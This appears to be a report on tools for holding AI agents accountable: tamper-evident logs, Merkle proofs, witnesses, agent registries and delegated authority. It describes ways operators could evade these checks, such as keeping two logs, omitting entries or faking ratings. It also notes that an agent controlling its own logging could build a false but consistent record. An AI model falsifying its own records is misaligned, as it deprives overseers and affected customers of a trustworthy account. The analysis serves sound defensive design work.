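The statements may be wrong even when nobody is lying. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card. Dishonest operators can leave agents out, so a site needs a way to catch and punish those who do. The site also has to decide who counts as one operator. One person can own fifty companies, and requiring a personhood credential for each operator would bring back the trade in rented credentials.

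## How tamper-evident logs work and what they leave unproved

Once an investigator knows which agent booked Ana's plumber, the next step is to find out what it did. The repairs company holds the records and may have a reason to change them. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who kept an earlier commitment to the log discover such a change, but it doesn't stop the company from making one.

Vendors often promise more than tamper evidence. A *tamper-proof* log is one that nobody can alter, which is hardly possible for a file on a disk the company owns. *Immutable* usually means that the software has no command for editing old entries, or that many parties hold copies, as on a blockchain. An administrator with access to the disk can get around a missing command. Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody compares the log with an earlier commitment, since otherwise the company could alter it for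 years unnoticed.

### From a chain to a tree

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash, so the last hash depends on the whole log. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash (initially 0) by 10, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The log records Ana's limit, the plumber's quote and the payment. In the altered version, the company has raised the limit to £450.

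| Entry | Original | Hash | Altered | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 150 | 49 | 450 | 46 |
| Quote | 400 | 82 | 400 | 52 |
| Payment | 400 | 8 | 400 | 11 |

If Ana received the final hash, 8, on the day of the booking, the company can't pass off the altered log, which ends in 11, as the original. The toy hash is easy to cheat because a limit of £251 also gives 49, but real hash functions make such substitutions impractical.

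If nobody outside the company has the final hash, the company can change the limit and recalculate every hash after it in a fraction of a second. The chain therefore protects only the entries that were already in the log when the company last gave a hash to someone outside.

Chains are also inefficient for checking a single entry. To confirm that her booking is in a log of a million entries, Ana might need data from every later entry. A Merkle tree requires far less data. For a log of eight entries, the company hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, is left. Below, H3 is the hash of entry 3, and H1–4 is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

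| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Halves | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Suppose Ana has the root and a copy of her booking, which is entry 6. The company can send her the hashes H5, H7–8 and H1–4 to prove that the log contains the booking.

1. Ana hashes her copy of the booking to get H6.
2. She hashes H5 and H6 together to get H5–6.
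3. She hashes H5–6 and H7–8 together to get H5–8.
4. She hashes H1–4 and H5–8 together and compares the result with the root.

This is an *inclusion proof*. If the company had put a different booking in the log, it could not find three hashes that lead from Ana's copy to the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs only twenty hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

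The company may also need to prove that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Suppose Ana kept the root from when the log had six entries, which was the hash of H1–4 and H5–6 together. The company sends her H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. Ana combines the first two and gets her old root. She then combines H5–6 with H7–8, combines the result with H1–4, and gets the new root. The same hashes for entries 1 to 6 produce both roots, so those entries haven't changed. For a log of a million entries, this *consistency proof* takes at most 21 hashes.

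### When the operator keeps two logs

A dishonest company could keep two logs. The one it shows Ana records a limit of £150, and the one it shows its insurer records a limit of £450. Each log has its own root and passes every inclusion and consistency check. Ana and the insurer could expose the company by comparing roots, because two different roots signed by the company for logs of the same length prove that it kept two versions. But they may have no reason to contact each other.

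Independent witnesses can make the comparison for them. In *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal for logs of agents' histories, each witness regularly fetches the latest root, checks the operator's signature, and checks a consistency proof against the last root it saw. If both checks pass, the witness countersigns the root and publishes the countersignature somewhere the operator can't write. Ana then accepts only roots that enough witnesses have countersigned.

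With five witnesses, one countersignature is not enough, because the company could show one log to the first witness and the other log to the second. If Ana and the insurer each insist on three, two conflicting roots would need six countersignatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If they insist on four, at least three would have to. This protection depends on the witnesses being independent, since five subsidiaries of the repairs company would provide no more protection than one.

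A witness's first countersignature on a log proves little, because the witness has no earlier root to compare with the current one. A company that had rewritten its log could rename it and ask the witness to sign it as a new log. *The Agent Record* therefore tells verifiers not to count first countersignatures, a rule its developers added after reviewing their own software.

Two outside reviewers also each found a case in which the software checked a signature using a key from the file it was checking, so a forger could have supplied a false record with a matching key. The developers later found that the software could accept forged proofs if the log's stated length exceeded about 4.3 billion entries, because of how some programming languages handle large numbers. Any of these faults could have misled someone relying on the software, though none was in the mathematics of Merkle trees.

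### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested logs of this kind record the certificates that identify websites. A browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority it trusts, so one careless or hacked authority puts every site at risk. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites, and someone used one to spy on people in Iran. Site owners had no reliable way to discover such certificates, so Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency to provide one.

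*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system in which certificate authorities send certificates to public logs, which return signed timestamps as evidence of submission. A browser can refuse any certificate that lacks these timestamps. Site owners, or monitoring services working for them, check new entries for certificates the owners never requested. The logs make it hard to use a false certificate without the site's owner finding out, but they don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

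In September 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had not requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said it had been testing its systems and reported 23 such test certificates, but Google found several more in the logs within minutes.

Google could enforce logging because it also made Chrome. Since the start of 2015, Chrome had required authorities to log certificates of the type Thawte had prepared, which is why the log contained the entry. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and extended the rule to every authority for certificates issued after April 2018. Later that year, Chrome stopped trusting all certificates from Symantec's old system.

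Log operators also face scrutiny. In August 2026, one log rejected most submissions for half an hour. Valsorda (2026) explained the fault on a public mailing list, in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, and reported that the log had lost none of the certificates it had accepted.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can still show different versions to different people (a split view), and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) reports that browser makers are moving to a format that merges certificates with their log entries, and that Google plans to have it in production by the end of 2027.

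Certificate Transparency had two advantages that logs of agents' actions lack. A certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so a few browser makers could require logging. Certificates are also meant for public use, so publishing them reveals fairly little. Ana's assistant can book a plumber whether or not anyone logs the booking, and she would not want the details in a public log.

### Proposals for agents

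The four proposals below adapt these methods to other records. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted only one of them. The other three are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless someone updates them.

| Proposal | What it records | Who controls the log | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
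| SCITT | Signed statements of any kind | A separate logging service | IETF Proposed Standard |
| AIVS | An agent's actions in one session | Whoever runs the session | Individual draft, September 2026 |
| AGTP-LOG | The creation, suspension and retirement of agents | The platform that issues the agent's identity | Independent draft, May 2026 |
| The Agent Record | Events in an agent's history and hashes of its memory | A registry, with outside witnesses | Individual draft, August 2026 |

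SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) generalises Certificate Transparency. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, presents it mainly as a way to log statements about software, such as the results of a security scan. The issuer signs a statement and sends it to a logging service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, adds the statement to the log, and returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The repairs company could use SCITT to log its agents' bookings, but it would still have to decide what each entry should contain.

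The Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (AIVS) is one person's draft, despite its name (Stone, 2026). It proposes that each log entry record the tool the agent used, the time, the cost, the inputs, the outputs and any error, with a hash chain connecting the entries. AIVS would pack a session's log into a single file, along with a program that checks it.

However, the chain doesn't cover the inputs, outputs or errors. Stone leaves them out so that software can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. If the log records that the assistant searched for plumbers with a maximum price of £150, the company could change that input to £450 and the checking program would still report the session as "intact and unmodified". The draft also promises "cryptographic proof" of which code an agent ran, but the code and its hash are both stored among the inputs, so the chain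 doesn't protect them either. A better design would remove the passwords first and then add a hash of the full remaining text to the chain. The software could then shorten the stored text and still detect other changes.

The signature in AIVS is optional, and without it anyone can change an entry and rebuild the whole chain. A signed file contains its own public key and checking program, so a careful recipient needs to get both from another source.

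*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes AGTP-LOG, part of a proposed communication protocol for agents. It requires the platform that issues an agent's identity to sign every log entry, so the agent can't forge or omit entries about itself. But like the log of the Agent Name Service, a registry, AGTP-LOG covers only events such as an agent's creation or suspension, so it wouldn't record the £400 booking.

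The separation also gives Ana little protection if the repairs company runs the platform. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could backdate entries, refuse valid ones or keep two logs, and leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version. The draft appears to contain a circular step. An agent's identifier is the hash of its founding document, and that document must include the log's receipt. But the log issues the receipt only for an entry that already contains the identifier.

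*The Agent Record* has the most developed rules for witnesses, and a registry with more than 600 agents already uses it. But the design is still largely the work of one project, and by August 2026 nobody outside that project had built a checking program from the specification alone.

### What a perfect log doesn't prove

Suppose the repairs company's log is cryptographically perfect, with no altered entries and no second version, and contains the entry "Customer approved £400". The log proves that the company recorded this at a certain point and hasn't changed it since, but not that Ana approved anything. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. Stone warns that an agent in charge of its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start.

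The log may also be incomplete. The company could record the booking but not the message in which Ana set her limit. In the Rathbun case, the operator could have started a log just after telling the agent to attack Shambaugh. Every entry would have been genuine, yet the log would have supported the operator's story that the agent acted on its own.

A log also doesn't establish why the agent acted as it did. The company can record the assistant's explanation, but that is more text from the same model and may not describe what led to the choice. According to Hood, recording an agent's intentions before it acts is a separate problem. If such a record said "book a plumber for at most £150" and the assistant then paid £400, the company couldn't argue that the assistant had never received the limit. An investigator still wouldn't know whether it forgot the limit, misread the price or followed an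 instruction to favour expensive partners. Finding out would probably require the company's instructions and an attempt to reproduce the error.

### Remedies for false and missing entries

Numbering the entries makes some deletions obvious. If the company produces messages 1 to 5 and 7 to 9, it has to explain what happened to message 6. But it can still hide a message by never numbering it, or remove the last few messages if no closing entry gives the total. Numbers work better when outsiders see them. If one plumber's confirmation has the number 41 and the next plumber's has 43, the company has to account for booking 42.

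Receipts from the other party to a transaction are stronger evidence because the company can't rewrite them. A plumber's signed confirmation of a £400 booking would contradict a log that omitted the booking or gave a different price. It wouldn't prove what limit Ana set, because the plumber never saw it. For that, Ana's phone could keep a copy of her message with a signed acknowledgement from the company. Log operators can also sign receipts. Under *The Agent Record*, anyone holding an operator's receipt for an entry that never appears in the log can publish it as evidence. Receipts can't cover everything, since nobody else is involved when an agent reads a file or decides to ignore a warning. The other party may also be helping with the deception.

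A log outside the agent's reach can capture some of those solitary actions. Stone recommends a separate trusted process, a hardware security module or an outside logging service. For example, a gateway could record each of the assistant's tool requests before forwarding it. The assistant couldn't skip the log unless it had another route to the tools, such as an ordinary web browser. The company can still tamper with the recording if it runs the gateway, although hardware attestation could help show which software the gateway was running. An outside firm would be more independent, but it would see customers' data.

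The most effective remedy may be to stop unlogged actions from taking effect. Birkholz and colleagues advise people not to accept a signed statement without a receipt from a log they trust. A bank could apply the same rule to agents' payments, much as browsers do with certificates, but those payments would then depend on the log being available. When the certificate log rejected submissions for half an hour, certificate authorities could use other logs. A bank that relied on a single log would have had to stop agents' payments or waive its rule.

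Ana could show that the booking exceeded her limit with just the plumber's confirmation and an acknowledged copy of her instructions. These records are much simpler than a witnessed log of everything the assistant did. That log matters when the dispute is about the steps in between, such as whether the assistant saw a cheaper plumber and ignored the offer.

### Erasing an entry

The company's log may contain Ana's address, her phone number and the hours when she is at home. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include legal claims. This right seems to conflict with the requirement that the log never lose an entry.

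Merkle trees allow a partial solution, because the root is computed from the hashes of the entries rather than directly from their text. The company can delete the text of entry 6 and keep H6, and the proofs for all the other entries still work. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a logging service to receive and store only hashes, so it never holds the text.

Someone can guess a phone number from its bare hash as easily as a price, so the company has to add a different long random string to each entry before hashing it. When the company later deletes both the text and the string, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash.

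Regulators could still object to keeping the hash. Colombia's regulator took a strict view of World's split iris codes, although those codes let World recognise a returning person, which this kind of hash doesn't. The position and time of an entry can also reveal, for instance, that a customer who has since asked for deletion complained on a certain day. Full entries in a public log are a worse problem, because the operator can't delete copies that other people hold.

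Removing sensitive details before logging is safer but easy to do badly. AIVS removes any input whose label contains words such as "password", "token" or "key". This rule would remove a search's "keywords" but leave Ana's home address.

Deletion can also help the company by destroying evidence against it. A log of hashes shows that an entry existed, but only someone with the text can prove what it contained. If Ana receives a copy of each entry about her, along with its random string, she can still prove its contents against an old root after the company has deleted its own copy. If only the company has the text, it may delete the entry and say it did so to protect her privacy. A court might reasonably be suspicious, but it would still not know what the entry contained.

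### Signatures that stop being safe

A dispute may arise years after an agent acted. If by then someone can forge signatures made with the old scheme, they could produce a false log that appears to carry the company's signature. The company could also disown a genuine log by claiming it was forged.

This risk became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography the internet relies on (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than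 previously planned.

The statement didn't name the affected algorithms. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that a discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but it also declined to name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It is therefore unknown whether the weaknesses affect any of the proposed logs for agents.

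Specialists disagreed about what an advisory issued by the US National Security Agency (NSA) on 2 December meant. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that signature schemes based on 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These include Ed25519, which both AIVS and *The Agent Record* use. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less confident, because the advisory's preference for larger curves and long RSA keys, on which Valsorda partly relied, already appeared in earlier NSA guidance and so may not reflect a new attack. Hurst added that the public wording isn't enough to tell which of them is right, and that organisations should speed up the move to post-quantum schemes in either case.

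Newer signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. A log format that has to last should therefore let operators replace the signature scheme. SCITT's format allows this because it labels each signature with its algorithm, whereas AIVS specifies only Ed25519.

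The current root of a Merkle tree covers every past entry, so the operator can protect old records by signing just that root with a new scheme, and the witnesses can countersign it the same way. A forger who later breaks the old scheme can't insert a false entry dated 2026 without changing the root, as long as the hash function remains secure. The new signature also protects older signatures inside the entries, such as Ana's on her instructions, by showing that they existed before it was made. But the operator has to re-sign before anyone can exploit the weakness in the old scheme, and operators can't tell how much time they have because the affected algorithms are still secret.

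## Registries of AI agents

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed an entry, but the entry may have been false from the start. An agent registry adds rules about who may have an entry, what someone must check before adding it, and who can remove it later. Suppose a plumber gets a booking from an agent that claims to be a repair company's assistant. A registry helps him if the agent's entry shows that the company runs this agent and hasn't withdrawn it.

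Registry designs differ in what they tie an agent's entry to. The Agent Name Service ties entries to web domains, ERC-8004 to blockchain tokens, a draft by Christopher Drake to security chips, and a proposal in the magazine AI Frontiers to legally responsible people and companies.

### The Agent Name Service

Only one party controls a web domain at a time, and website certificates already rely on this. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents. The repairs company would register its assistant at bookings.example.com as follows.

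1. The company applies to a registration authority, the organisation that runs the registry. It supplies the domain, a version number, at least one address where the agent accepts connections, and a public key for the agent.
2. The authority gives the company a random code to publish on its website or in the domain's records. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
3. The authority arranges two certificates. The *server certificate* covers the domain, like any website's certificate. The *identity certificate* covers the agent's full name, ans://v1.4.0.bookings.example.com, which includes the version.
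4. The authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a tamper-evident log modelled on SCITT.
5. The company publishes several records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. They tell other agents how to connect, link to the log entry, and give a hash of the server certificate.

The company is supposed to register a new version whenever it changes the agent's code or configuration. The domain stays the same, so customers can follow the agent's history across versions. Public certificate authorities are not allowed to issue certificates for such names, so a private authority issues the identity certificates. Anyone checking one must first install that authority's key.

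The plumber's software decides how much to check. Each level includes the checks above it.

| Level | What the software checks | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate | An agent elsewhere that pretends to be at the company's domain |
| Silver | Whether the certificate's hash matches the one in DNS | A false certificate from a careless or hacked authority |
| Gold | Whether the log contains the registration | An agent that the company never registered |

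The levels describe the check, not the agent, so two customers can reach different levels with the same assistant. Silver works only if the domain's owner signs its DNS records. Otherwise, the software falls back to Bronze. If the log is unreachable, the software falls back from Gold to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block the log can therefore avoid the strictest check, unless the plumber refuses to deal with agents that don't pass it. An agent can also carry a receipt from the log for use offline, but the receipt doesn't show whether the company later withdrew the agent.

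Even a Gold check doesn't show which software is running, because the company declares the version itself. If the company told the assistant to favour expensive partners and didn't register the change, the registry would still list version 1.4.0. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model, which ANS would not detect. They leave evidence about the running code to future work. The monitoring services they propose compare an agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but don't check its code. Registration does at least commit the company to a version, which could count against the company if an investigator later finds an undeclared change.

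Control of a domain also doesn't show which organisation is behind it. In another of the draft's examples, an agent is about to pay $50,000 to what looks like a supplier's invoicing agent, but an attacker has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. The basic procedure doesn't stop the attacker from registering that domain with ANS too, and the paying agent would then get a Gold result for the wrong company.

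An applicant can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for an organisation. These codes are public, so a code is good evidence only if somebody checks that the applicant is entitled to use it. The draft leaves checks on organisations to a separate process that applies only to some registrations. The paying agent would also need to get the supplier's correct code or domain from another source, such as the contract.

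One company may run both the registry and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who compromised that company could forge events with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root hash on a ledger that the company doesn't control. This would prevent the company from backdating an entry, but not from adding a new false one. The domain's real owner could find a false entry by watching the log, as website owners do with certificate logs.

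ANS has strong backing but little visible use. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to take on ANS, and launched it as a project on 10 November with eleven supporting organisations and a seven-document specification. The announcement's examples of early use are other tools that can work with ANS identities, such as the directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project. This compatibility makes adoption easier, but it doesn't show that many companies have registered agents. Before the launch, Open Source Watch called ANS "more of a roadmap than reality". The project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the specifications as drafts.

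ANS also has competitors. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes rival drafts from Verisign and Identity Digital, which run domain registries, and from Groundmark, a project that needs no central registration authority. In Groundmark's design, an identity service confirms who operates an agent and must disclose how it checked. The IETF held a special session on finding agents through DNS in July 2026 but had not yet formed a working group. Several of the companies involved make money from domain names and would benefit if every agent needed one. They include GoDaddy, which employs the first author of the ANS draft.

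### ERC-8004

ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, launched in late January 2026 and has no registration authority. *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) describes the standard's three registries. In the identity registry, an operator creates a token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. In the reputation registry, anyone can rate the agent from 0 to 100 and report measures such as its response time. The validation registry, which Lehmann lists as still in development, is for evidence from outside checks. For example, a validator could run an agent through a set of tests and publish a score (Quicknode, 2026).

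Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register, and nobody has to approve the file. The token proves only that a particular blockchain account owns the entry. It's the same kind of token used to trade digital art, so an owner can sell a well-rated entry to someone who did nothing to earn the ratings.

Open reviews are easy to fake. If an agent has two honest ratings of 20 and its owner creates fifty accounts that each rate it 100, its average rises to about 97 for the price of fifty transaction fees. Readers can ignore reviewers they don't know, but then somebody has to decide which reviewers are trustworthy, and ERC-8004 was designed to avoid having a gatekeeper.

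Counts of registered agents depend heavily on which blockchains a site includes and when the count is taken. Lehmann's counter had reached 1,172,447 registrations by about late May 2026. In mid-June, Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Agents on Ethereum Mainnet* listed 34,808 agents on Ethereum's main blockchain, where registering costs more than on the networks built around it. The developer Giri found three dashboards showing about 20,000, 22,000 and 107,000 agents.

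Few of these entries lead to a working agent. Of the registrations made up to 13 May 2026, only about 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one service that responded. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) also studied agents on Ethereum and concluded that early adoption consisted largely of registrations with little sign that the agents were operating.

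An analysis on the research forum ethresear.ch, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, looked at about 34,000 agents. It classed around 95% as inactive and found that owners had registered 61% in batches. About 40% belonged to owners with more than 250 agents each, so there were at most about 54 such owners. Batch registration doesn't prove duplication, since a company may have many different agents, but only 2% of the batch-registered agents were active, compared with 6% of the others.

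The same analysis found that 95% of agents had no recorded clients, another 4% had exactly one, and only 179 agents had two or more. Most agents therefore have no useful reputation yet, because a single reviewer could easily be the owner. The figures don't measure how many reviews are false. "Inactive" here means inactive in the registry, since an agent can be busy without anyone recording it.

One agent may also have several entries. According to Quicknode, most operators keep an agent's identity on Ethereum and collect its feedback on a cheaper blockchain. But ERC-8004 has no way to link entries on different blockchains, as *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* points out, so an agent with bad ratings on one can present a clean entry from another. TAP proposes that owners sign a statement linking their entries, and that penalties stay with the agent even if the owner later removes a link. This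 would help with owners who want their entries linked, but an owner hiding a bad record has no reason to sign.

### One device, one identity

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) bases permanent identity on hardware rather than domains, because a domain is leased and someone else can take it over when the lease lapses. An agent can enrol with a TPM, a security chip found in many computers.

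1. The computer sends a registrar, one of several competing companies that enrol agents, the manufacturer's certificate for a key inside its chip.
2. The registrar encrypts a random value so that only that chip can decrypt it. The chip uses the value to authenticate its replies while it creates a signing key for the agent. The registrar then knows that the signing key is inside a certified chip.
3. The registrar sends a hash of the chip's certified key to a single central registry, which refuses it if the chip already backs another identity.
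4. The registry gives the agent a permanent identifier made of random consonants.

The central registry never releases a chip, even after the agent retires. There must be only one registry, because if there were several, the same chip could back a separate identity in each.

Agents can also enrol with a physical security token such as a YubiKey, and the rule of one device per identity applies there too. It doesn't apply at the three lower levels, which cover secure enclaves, virtual chips and ordinary software keys. Whoever runs a cloud server can create any number of virtual chips, so agents on rented servers would often have to enrol at a lower level.

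In the April 2026 version of the draft, Drake claimed that requiring a separate device for each identity makes large-scale fraud "economically infeasible". The abstract of the October version no longer makes this claim. Whether fraud pays depends on how much a cheat can earn from each device before sites stop accepting it. If a suitable token costs $50, for example, the cheat must earn more than $50 from it to make a profit.

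| Scheme | Cost of tokens | Earnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 spam accounts that earn $5 each before sites ban them | $50,000 | $5,000 | Loses $45,000 |
| 2,000 votes that decide how to spend $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Breaks even |
| The same tokens in a second vote of the same size | Nothing more | $100,000 | Gains $100,000 |
| 100 false sellers that take $2,000 each | $5,000 | $200,000 | Gains $195,000 |

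The rule would therefore stop a lot of low-value spam but not fraud that gains a lot from each identity. It works better if sites share their bans, which the permanent identifier makes easy. But the identifier also lets sites link everything an agent does, unlike the service-specific pseudonyms of personhood credentials.

Cheats could avoid buying devices by paying people for the use of chips in their home computers, much as operators on Idena paid people to take tests. Drake acknowledges that malware may be able to use a computer's protected key. Someone who controls thousands of infected computers might enrol their chips for almost nothing, and the owners would later find their chips already enrolled. Drake also concedes that a dishonest registrar could invent hardware evidence. The central registry can detect duplicate hashes, but not a hash that belongs to no real chip.

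The rule also raises costs for honest companies. A company that wanted separate identities for a thousand agents would spend the same $50,000 as the spammer. Many would probably let a group of agents share one device, which has the same drawback as sharing a key.

The system is still in beta. As of October 2026, the chip procedure described above was only a proof of concept tested on four chips, and the working registrar still used an older method.

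The bigger problem for someone trying to find the person behind an agent is that Drake's registry lets agents enrol without a human operator, and its central record may not contain an operator's contact details. The registry gives an agent the lasting identity that thick identity requires, but not the link to a person that thin identity provides.

### Licence plates for agents

Hadfield and colleagues start with that link. Their licence-plate proposal came from a workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI laboratories, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would tie it to its principal, and the agent would then use *pairwise pseudonymous identifiers*. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means each party sees a different identifier, so the plumber and Ana's bank couldn't match their records.

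These identifiers resemble the pseudonyms of personhood credentials, except that the registry keeps a record linking each identifier to its principal. In Ana's case, it might work like this.

1. The assistant shows the plumber an identifier. For a small job he can ignore it or just confirm with the registry that it exists.
2. For a larger job, he can ask to see parts of the agent's profile. This may list the model it uses, the tests it has passed, what it has permission to do and who gave that permission. The agent can limit who sees this information.
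3. If the agent causes harm, the injured party can seek the principal's name. The registry may have placed it in escrow with a neutral third party, who discloses some or all of the data once the legal process requires it.

Much would depend on how easily someone could get a registry to reveal who is behind an agent. Hadfield and colleagues say that a counterparty could trace an agent by sending the registry a request "as necessary", but also that escrowed data should be released only after harm and through due process of law. If a request is enough, a landlord could claim libel to unmask a tenant who had used an agent to post a complaint. If it takes a court order, Ana probably won't pursue a £250 overcharge. A registry could set a lower threshold for disputes over payments than for those over speech, but someone would have to decide which kind each case was.

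If GitHub had required such an identifier from MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh could have asked a court to order the registry to name the operator. The operator might still have registered through a straw principal, or with a registry in a country that doesn't enforce foreign court orders. The proposal doesn't specify how carefully registries must verify a principal's identity, and linking an agent to the wrong person could be worse than not linking it to anyone.

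A registry that issues a new identifier for each counterparty may also learn whom each agent deals with. It could reduce this risk by dividing the records between two organisations. One would link identifiers to account numbers and the other would link account numbers to people, so neither could identify a principal alone.

Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new law or government body and could start with voluntary adoption. Checking identifiers would also be optional, so an agent without one could still deal with anyone who didn't ask for it.

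### Removing an agent

The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Who checks | What it proves about the principal | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | A registration authority | Control of a domain, and the organisation's identity only with extra checks | The operator withdraws it, or the authority revokes it when control of the domain changes |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody at entry, and reviewers or validators afterwards | Control of a blockchain account | The owner abandons it, since there is no gatekeeper to remove it |
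| Drake's registry | A registrar, which checks the device | Nothing | Someone with the agent's key retires it |
| Pairwise identifiers | A third-party registry | A link to a legal person, as reliable as the registry's checks | Hadfield and colleagues don't specify this |

A registration revoked under ANS cannot be reinstated. The authority must also revoke a registration if a different operator proves control of the same domain and registers a version there. This protects customers after a sale, but a thief who hijacked the repairs company's domain for an hour could get the genuine assistant's registration revoked. The company would then have to recover the domain and register the assistant again.

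For less certain cases, ANS has a reversible step called suppression. It begins when outside monitors report that an agent's records no longer match the log. One report isn't enough, and the authority must confirm the mismatch itself before it publishes a suppression notice. Directories that follow the log then stop listing the agent. Both procedures concern the accuracy of an agent's identity records, not its behavior, so an assistant that overcharged every customer could keep its entry as long as its records matched.

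Drake goes further and gives no registrar, registry or governing body the power to revoke an identity. This protects agents from arbitrary removal but makes them harder to hold accountable, because an agent that has caused harm keeps its entry until someone with its key retires it. A court could have a registrar's accreditation withdrawn, but this would affect every agent the registrar serves, and each could move to another registrar. If someone steals an agent's only device, the owner has no other key with which to disable it, and the thief can sign as the agent. Owners can reduce this risk by enrolling a second device and keeping it somewhere safe.

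Websites and customers can still refuse an agent that remains in the registry. A ban is more effective if the operator can't cheaply return under another identity. A new entry requires a transaction fee on ERC-8004, another domain under ANS, and another device at the upper levels of Drake's system. A registry of principals could be stricter by refusing new identifiers to a person it had suspended, although a principal with several companies might register the next agent through another company.

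Revocations don't take effect everywhere at once. ANS aims for a revoked identity certificate to appear on the authority's revocation lists within five minutes. Drake suggests that the passes agents present to websites last about five minutes, and a pass issued just before someone disables the key can remain usable until it expires. An agent that makes one payment per second could make 300 in that time. For large payments, the recipient should check the agent's current status instead of trusting a recent pass or a stored receipt.

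A registry must keep the evidence of who ran an agent even after the agent is removed. ANS keeps past registrations in its log, and Drake's registry keeps retired identities permanently. A registry that holds the names of principals would have to keep them at least until the deadline for legal claims has passed, even if a principal asks it to delete them sooner.

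## Delegating authority from a person to an agent

A plumber can use a registry entry to find out which company runs Ana's assistant, but not whether Ana allowed the assistant to spend £400. To check that, the plumber needs a record that includes evidence from Ana herself.

### Using the owner's login

The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's password. This is *impersonation*, because websites then treat the agent as its owner. If Ana's agent logs in to a booking site as Ana and books a £400 visit, the site's log shows only that her account made a booking. The log would look the same if Ana had booked the visit herself and later regretted it, or if a thief had used her password. If Ana told the agent to spend no more than £150, the site can't enforce that limit because it doesn't know about it. Ana also can't revoke the agent's access without changing her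 own password.

Under *delegation*, the agent shows its own identity and a grant from its principal. The site's log can then record that a particular agent made the booking under a grant from Ana with a £150 limit. This makes it hard for the site to blame Ana if it accepted £400 anyway, or for Ana to blame the site if she typed an extra zero and authorised £1,500. If the agent had impersonated Ana instead, an investigator might still piece some of this together from network addresses or the operator's own files, but the site's log would be little help.

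Impersonation can also cause harm when everyone is honest. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can only read text, but the portal treats it as a human doctor and gives it a specialist's video assessment along with the written records. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. With information about the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

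### Authenticated delegation, step by step

South and colleagues want services to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one site with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar. The company that holds the person's account, called the identity provider, issues *tokens*, short statements that other services can check.

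1. Ana logs in to her identity provider, which issues a user ID token with information about her. Ordinary logins already use these.
2. She registers the assistant with the provider, or the repairs company's software does it for her. The assistant gets an agent ID token, which contains its identifier and may also describe its abilities and limitations.
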